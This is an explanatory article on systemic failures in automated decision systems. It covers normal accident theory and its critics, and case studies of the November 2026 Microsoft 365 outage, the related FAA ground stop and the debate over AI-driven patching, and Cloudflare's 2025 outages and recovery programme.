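# System-wide failures in adaptive, data-driven and automated decision systems

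## What makes a failure systemic

Automated decision systems are computer programs that choose between courses of action and often carry out the choice. They approve loans, trade shares, rank job applicants, route network traffic and drive cars. Some change with use, many derive their behaviour from data, and many act without a person checking each step. When one goes wrong, the damage is often small, such as a bad score for one applicant or a page that fails to load. A failure is systemic when the harm arises from how parts interact or from what they share, and reaches well beyond the part where it began. Sociologists and engineers developed most of the concepts for such failures by studying nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft.

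The word "systemic" also has a legal meaning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) follows the European Union's AI Act, which applies the word to risks that threaten interests such as public health, safety or fundamental rights and whose harms can spread rapidly along the value chain. The Act presumes such a risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That test concerns a model's size, but a systemic failure in the engineering sense depends on a mechanism and can happen with a small model or no model at all.

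### Three features that come apart

An adaptive system changes its behaviour after deployment, through retraining, updating or feedback. A phone keyboard, for example, starts to suggest an unusual surname after its owner has typed it a few times. The outputs of a data-driven system depend on data it was fitted to or reads while running, as well as on what its programmers wrote. An app that names a plant from a photograph is data-driven because its developers fitted a model to labelled pictures rather than writing down what each plant looks like. A route planner that reads current traffic speeds is also data-driven, even if people wrote every one of its rules. In a fully automated system, decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Overdraft fees usually work this way. When the balance drops below zero, the bank's program applies the charge without anyone looking at it first.

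The overdraft program is fully automated but does not learn. The same was true of the core of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used a rule written by people to raise debts against benefit recipients without human review. The plant app uses a learned model but only gives advice, since the user decides whether to eat the berries. The keyboard adapts but does not act on its own. These distinctions matter for diagnosis because replacing Robodebt's rule with a learned model would not have added the missing review, and adding a reviewer would not necessarily have corrected the rule.

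The distinction between advising and acting is less clear than the definitions suggest, though. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) describes an experiment by Crocoll and Coury in which people using imperfect automated aids performed better when the aid only reported the situation than when it recommended a decision. This is only one experiment, but it gives some reason to doubt that a person's approval is always an independent check.

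### When parts fail and when systems do

In engineering, "failure" has a narrow meaning. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as the inability of a component to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they worked as designed. A component failure therefore means that one part did not meet its specification, while a system failure is a loss that the whole system produces. Either can occur without the other. In a fail-safe design, for example, the system goes into a harmless state when a part breaks.

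Many accidents combine component and systemic failures. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, according to Hora de Carvalho's summary of an analysis by Skraaning and colleagues, a faulty sensor sent wrong angle data to an automated program, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. The sensor fault was a component failure. But some pilots who knew of a switch that turned the program off regained control quickly, while others didn't know about it because the documentation and training hadn't told them. A better sensor would have helped, and so would a better explanation of the automation, but inspecting the sensor alone could not have shown that the explanation was inadequate.

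Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, based the best-known theory of system failure on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and restated it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. Four failures coincided. Three had happened at the plant before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow thinks the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

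Perrow traced the accident to two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between parts, which lead to sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others. Perrow's signs of tight coupling are that the process cannot wait, its steps run in only one order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies and staff have little slack.

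Under the theory, a system must be both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, so one broken part brings down others, but it is simple enough that everyone understands what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the consequences spread before anyone understands them.

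"Normal" here means inherent in the design, not frequent. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow reserves the term for accidents in which everyone tried very hard to be safe. He therefore excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he attributes to failures of management. His remedy is modularity: designers should divide a system so that trouble in one module stays there, and society should abandon some systems that can't be divided. He distrusts the more usual remedy of adding backups and safety devices, because each addition brings new interactions. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

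In Perrow's theory, tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. Complex systems need discretion lower down, among the people close enough to make sense of a strange interaction. Perrow found no clear way to have both. Full automation favours speed and removes from the decision process the people who might have noticed something odd.

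Leveson's central claim is that an accident can happen without any component failing, whereas Perrow's accidents still begin with component failures. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft that crashed on arrival. Its landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers had expected. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and points out that more reliable components could not have prevented it. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can therefore be reliable but unsafe if it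 consistently makes its product while poisoning the neighbourhood.

Her account is often the better fit for decision systems. Software does not wear out as a valve does, and a program that causes harm has frequently done exactly what its specification required. A learned model may not even have a specification of correct behaviour for the situation that arose.

### Can anyone test the theory?

The main difficulty with Perrow's theory is measurement. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object that he defines his two properties vaguely and then assigns whole industries to a place on his chart, although designs within an industry vary a great deal. The chart also seems to predict accidents poorly. Nuclear weapons are in its most dangerous quadrant, yet none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. Commercial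 aircraft are in the same quadrant but have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which Perrow placed much lower, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred the degree of coupling partly from how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular.

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its loose concepts leave even that category unclear. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory is probably not falsifiable. A system that has run safely for a long time may still have a normal accident later, and an analyst can draw the system's boundary so that a given event does or does not count as one. A rival school, with leading figures including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied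 organisations with long safety records, such as American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited these records to technical expertise, close attention to problems and a habit of learning from them, and took the records as proof that good organisation can keep a complex, tightly coupled system safe.

Perrow has a fair answer to the objection about accident rates. His theory concerns a kind of accident that he expects to be rare because so many things must coincide. On his account, mining accidents are mostly preventable component failures, so their number is little evidence for or against his theory. Leveson and colleagues also get one counterexample wrong. They treat oil refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow rated low, and note their high accident rates, but Perrow listed chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

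The rival school cites air traffic control as a safe organisation, but Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors that do not interact, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. If Dulac and colleagues are right, the example supports Perrow. Their reply avoids the circularity of the original theory because an inspector can check separation distances and handover rules before any accident happens, so "loosely coupled" is not just another name for "safe".

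Few people have done that kind of checking. Wolf (2001), in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*, remarks on how few tests the theory had received since 1984. In a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between reliability and the availability of resources, which he treats as a factor associated with coupling. Sammarco (2005) looked for ways to measure Perrow's complexity in the requirements of computer systems. Wolf's 2002 result relies on a proxy for one property in one industry, so it is thin support for a general law. Complexity and coupling are more useful for examining a particular design, by asking which parts can affect each other unexpectedly and how long anyone has to step in.

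### How trouble spreads

Perrow's features of complex systems include feedback loops and "common-mode connections", where several parts depend on the same thing. Together with tight coupling, these suggest four ways that trouble spreads through a decision system, and real incidents often combine them.

Automated systems can make mistakes faster than people can correct them. If a faulty system takes r wrong actions a minute, each wrong action costs c, and people need T minutes to notice the fault and stop it, the loss is roughly r × c × T. A thousand bad orders a minute at ten dollars each come to $300,000 in half an hour. r was very large in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, and when the trading firm Knight Capital suffered its losses in 2012. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools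 such as a terminal or a database, raise the same problem when they have access to live systems. Robodebt was slower, but T ran to years. A wrong debt triggered no alarm or crash, so the scheme kept issuing them.

In a correlated failure, many units fail at the same time because they share a model, a data source or a condition. The failure does not have to spread from one unit to another. If two independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred uses, both fail together once in ten thousand, but if they always fail for the same reason, both fail once in a hundred and the second adds no protection. The space shuttle Challenger had a primary and a backup O-ring, and Leveson and colleagues note that the two did not fail independently. The backup had also made managers more confident about launching in the cold. When many employers use the same hiring model, it can reject the same applicant at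 all of them, and a fleet of robotaxis running the same software version can all stop at once in the same situation.

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data or conditions that determine its later outputs. The standard example is a predictive policing program that sends patrols to the districts with the most recorded crime. The patrols record more crime there, and the program uses those records in its next predictions. It may follow its specification at every step. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also involved a feedback loop. The company tuned the model partly on users' approval, so people's reactions to a model's outputs helped shape its later behaviour.

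A cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one part makes the next more likely to fail. For example, an overloaded server drops out, its work moves to neighbouring servers, and they overload in turn. How far a cascade spreads depends on coupling between systems as well as within them. Around the start of 2000, programs that stored years as two digits risked misreading the date. Cash machines, credit card systems and power plants suffered faults, but Perrow observed that the faults stayed isolated, and he admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. In November 2025, a file that fed a model at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted much of its network. An outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's suite of email and office services, is the clearest example of a cascade because it happened in conventional software,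 where people wrote the rules and no component had learned from data. It therefore serves as a control, since learning is not needed to explain any feature it shares with a failure in a learned system.

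## A cascade without learning: Microsoft 365, November 2026

At 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email and calendar service, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted until 16:10 UTC the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. British hospitals cancelled some operations and switched to paper records, a Toronto hospital network declared an infrastructure failure, and law enforcement agencies struggled to process bail payments. One firm, the Anderson Economic Group, made an early estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

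Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the outage to a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions expose it. The defect was in the gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to Exchange Online and other services. Three conditions exposed it: some gateway servers were offline, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service had moved onto the remaining ones, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft maintains that servers without the defect would have handled all three conditions at once.

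### A fix that passed its tests

Microsoft introduced the defect in July 2026, in a fix for an earlier problem with the same servers. The company used a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of the system first and expanding it only if nothing went wrong. According to Microsoft's preliminary findings, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, the change spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without trouble. A staged rollout can reveal only the faults that conditions trigger while engineers are watching, and the conditions that triggered this one did not occur together until November.

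Under heavy load, the defect caused lock contention. A server handles many connections at once by spreading them across its processor cores. When several tasks need the same resource, such as a shared list of open connections, a lock makes them take turns, because simultaneous changes could corrupt the resource. The wait is usually too short to matter. But if, to take an invented example, each task held the lock for a thousandth of a second, the lock could serve at most 1,000 tasks a second, however powerful the machine. If 1,100 arrived each second, the queue would grow by 100 every second. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the failure used up processor time and memory on Microsoft's newer servers until they stopped responding.

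Microsoft had run load tests, which send artificial traffic to a server to see how much it can handle. The tests missed the defect because the laboratory used a different mix of traffic and, as Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained in a post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), mostly weaker machines with fewer cores. Although a stronger server can usually handle more load, lock contention can reverse this, because extra cores bring more tasks to the lock at the same moment without making the lock any faster. The newest servers were therefore the most vulnerable.

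### How the failure spread

Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems so that a service can switch, or "fail over", from one to the other when something goes wrong. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, Teams failed over to the primary gateway, which also carries Exchange Online. This was a routine safety measure, but it increased the load on the primary gateway and changed its traffic patterns. Over the following hours, isolated servers in some regions began to fail.

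Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already offline. Microsoft attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day in its preliminary findings, but to planned maintenance in its final report. The two explanations may be compatible, because Lamanna said routine maintenance was already returning the missing servers to use. He also said the gateway had enough spare capacity that their absence alone would have had no effect.

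When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic management automatically reroutes its users to healthy ones. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that this happens often and normally keeps the service running. On 12 November, the rerouting put more load on servers that had the same defect.

Suppose a service has 100 identical servers that can each carry 1 unit of traffic, and users send 84 units in total. Each server carries 0.84. With 14 servers offline, the other 86 carry 84/86, or about 0.98 each, which is still within capacity. If three more fail, the remaining 83 must carry 84/83, or about 1.01 each, and all of them are overloaded. Each further failure increases the load on the remaining servers, so they fail too, even though users have not sent any extra traffic.

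More generally, if n working servers share a load L equally and each can carry at most c, they become overloaded once n falls below L/c. Conditions that are harmless on their own can therefore bring a system close to overload when they combine. Suppose that 10 of the 84 units came from a failover like the one at Teams. Without that extra traffic and with all 100 servers running, 27 servers would have to fail before the rest became overloaded. That number would fall to 17 with only the extra traffic, to 13 with only 14 servers offline, and to three with both.

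The example simplifies the real system but captures the feedback loop between failures and redirected traffic. In practice, a server's effective limit was the load at which the July defect stopped it, not the most its hardware could handle. That limit was also not exact, since Microsoft describes the redirected traffic as making the remaining servers more likely to fail.

More than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Most accounts apply this figure to the whole gateway, but El Cronista's summary of the final report limits it to servers in North America.

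Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units, with barriers between units and between regions that should have contained the damage. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Lamanna attributed the failure of these barriers to "a separate issue" that he did not describe. This is a serious gap in his explanation, because the defect and the load explain why individual servers failed, but the outage became global because the barriers did not hold. Perrow recommends this kind of modularity, but the outage shows that a system designed to be modular can still fail to contain a cascade.

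### Why the repair took a day

Microsoft's first public updates blamed "elevated load". This was correct but misleading, like the instrument readings at Three Mile Island. The surviving servers were overloaded, but total traffic had not risen. Engineers worked this out by 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, but did not find until about 00:30 UTC that competing processes were preventing the servers from handling connections.

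Engineers often end an outage by undoing the latest change. Here the faulty change was several months old, so Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a release could not remove it quickly. Engineers had to build an update that restored the earlier code. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to use.

Servers brought back online also failed again as soon as traffic reached them. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* explains that mail servers outside Microsoft kept retrying undelivered messages, so a backlog was waiting for each repaired machine. In the invented example, if only 20 servers are still working, each faces 4.2 units of traffic, and repairing one more lowers that only to 4.0. Repairing servers one at a time therefore does not work unless engineers also cut the traffic. Microsoft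 limited some kinds of traffic, disabled part of the automatic redirection and repaired servers in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at once.

Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, which could stop using the faulty gateway, recovered sooner than Exchange Online, which could not. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, partly because it had extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours. After a further period of monitoring and clearing the backlog, it declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

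Microsoft plans to change more than the faulty code. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026), the company will make its failure zones smaller, partition gateway capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure. These changes would loosen the coupling between parts of the system, which should also help against defects not yet discovered.

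### The ground stop and the other outages

On 13 November, while Microsoft was still restoring email, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flight departures across the United States because controllers were receiving unreliable information. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports the agency's preliminary explanation that old telecommunications equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators looked at a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a contractor had been installing a new router. The FAA blocked both locations from the network, which helped stabilise it.

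Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working throughout, and controllers landed aircraft safely. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Four days later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause was still unclear.

More outages followed over the next few days, and the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* collected the explanations. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug for the failure of its banking services, and Apple blamed an unspecified internal update. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose classified internal network had failed, said the disruption occurred during "scheduled routine maintenance". The hotel company Marriott also had a major outage.

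### Did a rush to patch cause them?

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed that the outages share a cause. AI tools now find security flaws in enormous numbers of systems very quickly. Companies and agencies feel pressure to patch those flaws before attackers can use them, and often install several patches together. This breaks systems that were not built for such rapid change. If he is right, AI contributes to the outages even though it does not operate any of the systems that fail.

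Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, applied the same idea to the NSA. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that she told the Financial Times that multiple patches will sometimes lead to outages, and added, "I suspect that is what occurred here." Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems.

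There is some evidence for the pressure they describe. Google warned the same week that attackers were using language models to scan software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack on it. An organisation that delays a patch therefore takes a greater risk than before. But pressure to patch is not evidence that a patch caused any particular outage. An investigator would need to show that the change behind the outage was a security patch, that AI had found the flaw the patch fixed, and that haste had let a fault through.

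Warner's explanation fits Microsoft's outage poorly. The company called the July change a fix for a previous issue, which does not show that it was a security patch or that AI helped find the problem. The change was rolled out over several weeks and then worked normally for three months, which does not look like a November rush. Engineers may have hurried the original fix, but the known gap in testing came from the company's normal choice of test hardware and traffic. The explanation could still apply indirectly if the planned maintenance that took servers offline was security patching, but that is a guess.

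The FAA's account focuses on a new router and a flood of connection attempts, which is closer to Clayton's broader claim about upgrades than to Warner's claim about flaws found by AI. Apple's update and the NSA's maintenance could have included urgent patches, although the words "scheduled" and "routine" suggest otherwise. JPMorgan's description, "software bug", is too vague to support or contradict the theory.

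The official denials don't settle the matter either. Microsoft said the outage was unrelated to AI agents, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Both could be right about the immediate cause even if AI increased the pressure to make changes. Marcus Rogers, a cybersecurity specialist at Purdue, objected that organisations were ruling out a cyberattack while admitting they did not know the cause. His criticism of the early statements is fair, since Microsoft blamed elevated load, then an earlier network capacity upgrade, before it described the July fix. Microsoft's final account is much more detailed, but it is still the company's own explanation of its failure.

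T.J. Marlin, the chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, argued that so many failures together were too improbable to be coincidence and suggested a shared cause, such as a vendor, an update or AI. Without knowing how often large organisations normally have outages, though, nobody can say how improbable the cluster was. After two very visible failures, journalists and officials were also more likely to notice others and group them. Herbert Lin of Stanford was more cautious, saying that a common agent seemed very unlikely but that he could not rule it out.

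The patching-rush theory is therefore a plausible conjecture about a general trend, but nobody has shown that rushed patching contributed to any of these outages. Microsoft has publicly identified a defect and a sequence of events. The FAA has identified the overload and two suspect locations, but had not established the root cause by the time of Duffy's statement. A fair test of Warner's claim would compare outages before and after the increase in AI-assisted patching and determine how many began with a hurried security fix.

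The Microsoft outage is a baseline for the cases involving learned systems because it had several features that made it easier to handle, any of which can be missing when a learned model fails. Testers who know the relevant hardware and traffic can recreate the conditions that expose the defect. Engineers traced the cause to a particular change and could restore the earlier code. Users noticed the failure at once because their email stopped working, although the defect had gone unnoticed for months.

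## A model's input file stops a network: Cloudflare, November 2025

A year before the Microsoft outage, on 18 November 2025, a file that fed a machine-learning model stopped much of Cloudflare's network. About 20% of all websites use the company's services, according to a W3Techs figure in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, Uber, Zoom and X among the services that went fully or partly offline. The outage began with the model's input data and how the surrounding software handled it, rather than with a bad prediction.

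Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, gave a detailed account the same day.

### What the model does

Visitors to a website that uses Cloudflare reach it through Cloudflare's servers. A program called the core proxy applies the site's security settings to each request, then returns a saved copy of the page or fetches a fresh one from the site's own servers. One module of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a model to estimate whether a request came from a person or a bot (an automated program). Some bots index pages for search engines, while others try stolen passwords or flood a site with traffic.

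Each request gets a score from 1 to 99. Cloudflare is "quite certain" that a request with a score of 1 is automated and that one with a score of 99 is human. Each site decides how to use the scores. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggests blocking requests that score 1 to 29 unless they come from a known good bot.

A feature is a single trait the model uses to make its prediction. According to Cloudflare's *Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies*, the features draw on technical fingerprints of the request, the visitor's behaviour, and statistics from across the network. One feature might be the number of similar requests Cloudflare has seen in the past few minutes.

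The proxy reads a file that lists the features. A database query generated a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine on the network without anyone approving it. The company wanted this speed because bot operators change their methods quickly to avoid detection.

### From a permission to a crash

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database cluster that produced the file. They wanted to apply limits to each user separately so that one user's bad query could not affect the others.

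The database software, ClickHouse, spreads a large table over many machines. Users normally query a combined table in a database called "default", which gathers its rows from underlying tables in another database, "r0". Before the change, a user who listed a table's columns saw only those in "default". Afterwards, the list also included those in "r0".

The program that built the feature file relied on such a list. Its query named the table but not the database, which had made no difference while only one database was visible. Now the query returned duplicates. For a table with columns A, B and C, it would return A, A, B, B, C, C instead of A, B, C. The query fetched only each column's name and type, so nothing in the result marked the second A as a copy, and the program wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features.

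Bot Management reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features, to save time and stop the module from using too much memory. It normally used about 60 features, but the bad file contained more than 200. Prince's figures don't quite match. He says that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features. He also says that the query result more than doubled, but he does not explain how the number of features more than tripled.

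The newer version of the proxy checked the number of features and produced an error because there were too many. Its programmers had used an instruction called "unwrap", which returns the result of an operation if it succeeds and stops the program if it fails. The proxy crashed, and visitors whose requests depended on Bot Management saw an error page.

Much of this resembles Leveson's component interaction accidents. The new permissions worked as intended, the database returned accurate information, and the limit prevented the module from using too much memory. The unhandled error looks more like an ordinary programming mistake. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a software reliability blog, warns against assuming that the programmer was careless, because Prince does not describe the reasoning behind the code. A file that came from Cloudflare's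 own systems and used less than a third of the available space may have seemed safe.

Engineers usually check customer input because it may be wrong or malicious. Prince's first remedy was to apply the same kind of checks to files that Cloudflare generates. The engineers who changed the permissions had little reason to think about bots, and such hidden dependencies are common in systems that learn from data.

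The crash then disrupted services that relied on the proxy, including Workers KV, which stores data for other programs, and Access, which controls logins to customers' applications. Turnstile, a tool that checks whether a visitor is human, also stopped loading. Cloudflare used Turnstile on the login page of its own dashboard, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not change their settings during the outage. Debugging tools collected extra information about every error, which used processor time and slowed the traffic that still got through.

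### Why the network kept recovering

For a while, the network alternated between failing and recovering. Engineers were gradually updating permissions across the database cluster, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. A good file restored service until the next bad one arrived. Once they had updated the whole cluster, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

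Cloudflare had used a kind of staged rollout for the database but not for the file, so each bad file still went to the whole network. The staging made the failure intermittent, which made the cause harder to find, but it did not make the failure any smaller.

*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a network monitoring service owned by Cisco, describes how the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. It attributes the pattern to proxies refreshing their files at different times. The timing differences may have contributed, but they don't explain why some of the new files were good, which Prince's account does.

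Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack that floods a network with traffic from many machines. Internal errors do not usually fix themselves and then return, and there had been a recent series of very large attacks. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, went down at the same time, so the engineers reasonably thought that someone might be attacking both. Prince says the timing was a coincidence.

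An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers were not confident that the feature file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped the creation of new files at 14:24 and had sent out an earlier, good version by 14:30, when most traffic began to flow normally. Diagnosis took about two of the roughly three hours. The repair was much easier than Microsoft's because an old file could replace the new one. A backlog of login attempts later overwhelmed the dashboard, much as retried emails had overwhelmed Microsoft's repaired servers. The last services recovered at 17:06.

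### The same file in two proxies

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time, and both versions received the bad file. The new proxy crashed, while the old one kept running but could not calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero.

In Cloudflare's documentation, a score of zero means "not computed". But a site that blocks every score below 30 also blocks zero, so it would have turned away people as well as bots. Prince says that customers with rules to block bots "would have seen large numbers of false positives", while those who did not use the scores in their rules were unaffected. Zero was a poor way to represent a missing score because it is next to the numbers that mean "almost certainly a bot". A separate value that no ordinary rule could match would have avoided the problem.

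For sites that did not use the scores, the old proxy clearly handled the bad file better. For sites that blocked low scores, it is less obvious which proxy did better. Visitors could not get in either way, but the new proxy produced server errors, which Cloudflare counts and which normally stay very low. The old proxy's blocks looked like a security rule working normally, so its failure was nearly silent, and Prince's chart of server errors would not include the people it affected.

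Cloudflare did not assign customers to the two proxies at random, and Prince does not say how many people the old one wrongly blocked, so nobody outside the company can work out which version did more harm. However, at 13:05 the engineers switched Workers KV and Access to an earlier version of the proxy because the bad file did less damage on that version.

### Speed against caution

Cloudflare already released software in stages. *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published on 19 December, explains that a new release goes first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If something goes wrong, the system can reverse the release automatically. Changes to configuration, meaning the settings and data that software reads while running, skipped these steps and reached most of the network within seconds. The feature file counted as configuration,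 although a bad one could stop the proxy just as bad code could.

Releasing such files more slowly could give attackers more time. Suppose Cloudflare sent each new file to 1% of the network, then to 10%, 50% and 100%, with five minutes between stages. Half of the network would get every update 15 minutes late, and by then three newer files would exist. But a file that crashed the proxy would affect only 1% of the network if engineers or an automatic check stopped it within five minutes.

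Frequent updates strengthen the case for caution. One file every five minutes is about 105,000 a year, so even if only one in 100,000 were bad, Cloudflare could expect roughly one bad file a year. The company concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Some precautions would barely slow the file's release. A program could have counted the features in each file before publishing it and rejected any file with more than 200. Martin Greenfield, chief executive of the monitoring company Quod Orbis, argued in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* that automated configuration "also scales failure" when it spreads instantly, and that Cloudflare needed automatic checks before files went live. Such checks catch only the faults that someone has anticipated. A staged rollout can catch others, and this fault, unlike Microsoft's,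 would have shown up at once, because the bad file crashed the new proxy as soon as it loaded.

Cloudflare could also have limited the damage after the bad file arrived. *Code Orange* identifies two places where better error handling would probably have spared customers. The module could have used safe default settings when it couldn't read the file, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the module failed. Engineers call the second option "failing open". It lets some bots in, but the alternative, "failing closed", blocks every visitor.

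ThousandEyes observed some customers failing open by hand, redirecting visitors straight to their own servers. This restored their sites but removed Cloudflare's bot protection and made some sites slower. When X did this, the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, because visitors there had to connect to more distant servers.

### Were the remedies in place?

On the day of the outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' input, add more global "kill switches" for turning features off, stop error reports from using up system resources, and review how every module of the proxy handled errors.

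Seventeen days later, on 5 December, another configuration change caused an outage (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, Cloudflare began a staged rollout of a change that let its proxy inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through the global configuration system, which applied changes to the whole network within seconds instead of in stages.

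The engineers used a kill switch that had worked before but had never been used on this type of rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code failed when it looked for the rule's results, which did not exist. Sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

This time only the old proxy failed. Cloudflare credits Rust, the new proxy's programming language, with preventing this kind of mistake. But the code that crashed in November was also written in Rust, so switching to Rust was not enough to make the proxy handle unexpected data safely.

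After the December outage, Cloudflare said that the main remedies it had planned would have helped but that it had not finished deploying them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) cautions against concluding that Cloudflare had become less reliable, because random events often cluster. If 12 plane crashes fell at random across 12 equal months, the chance of exactly one in each month would be only about 0.005%. This is a good reason not to infer a trend from two outages, but it does not excuse their shared weakness, which was that one unstaged change could reach the entire network.

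*Code Orange* set an end-of-March 2026 deadline for extending staged rollouts to configuration. Before then, the programme contributed to another outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers were replacing a risky manual process with an automated one. The new software was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Its request for the list of those blocks left the filter's value blank, so the software received every customer's blocks and began deleting them all.

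As in November, a program acted on a list from another system without checking that the list was plausible. The damage was smaller because this program withdrew the blocks gradually. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Cloudflare was still building the system that would have allowed a quick rollback, and it restored the last blocks at 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the engineer stopped the program. Tuber and Trumic said the company would add a circuit breaker to stop deletions that were too fast or too broad.

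On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. "In most cases", its internal configuration changes now go through a staged rollout that can reverse itself. If the proxy receives a bot file it cannot read, it should keep using the old one or, if there is none, let traffic through. A new rule bans "unwrap" from almost all of the company's code, and AI tools check for violations.

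These measures address the causes of the November outage and would probably have prevented it or kept it small. However, the evidence that they work comes from Cloudflare, which says "in most cases" without listing the exceptions. Later reports of trouble don't settle whether the measures work. Users reported problems on 3 September 2026, but Cloudflare denied any significant disruption, according to International Business Times Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026).

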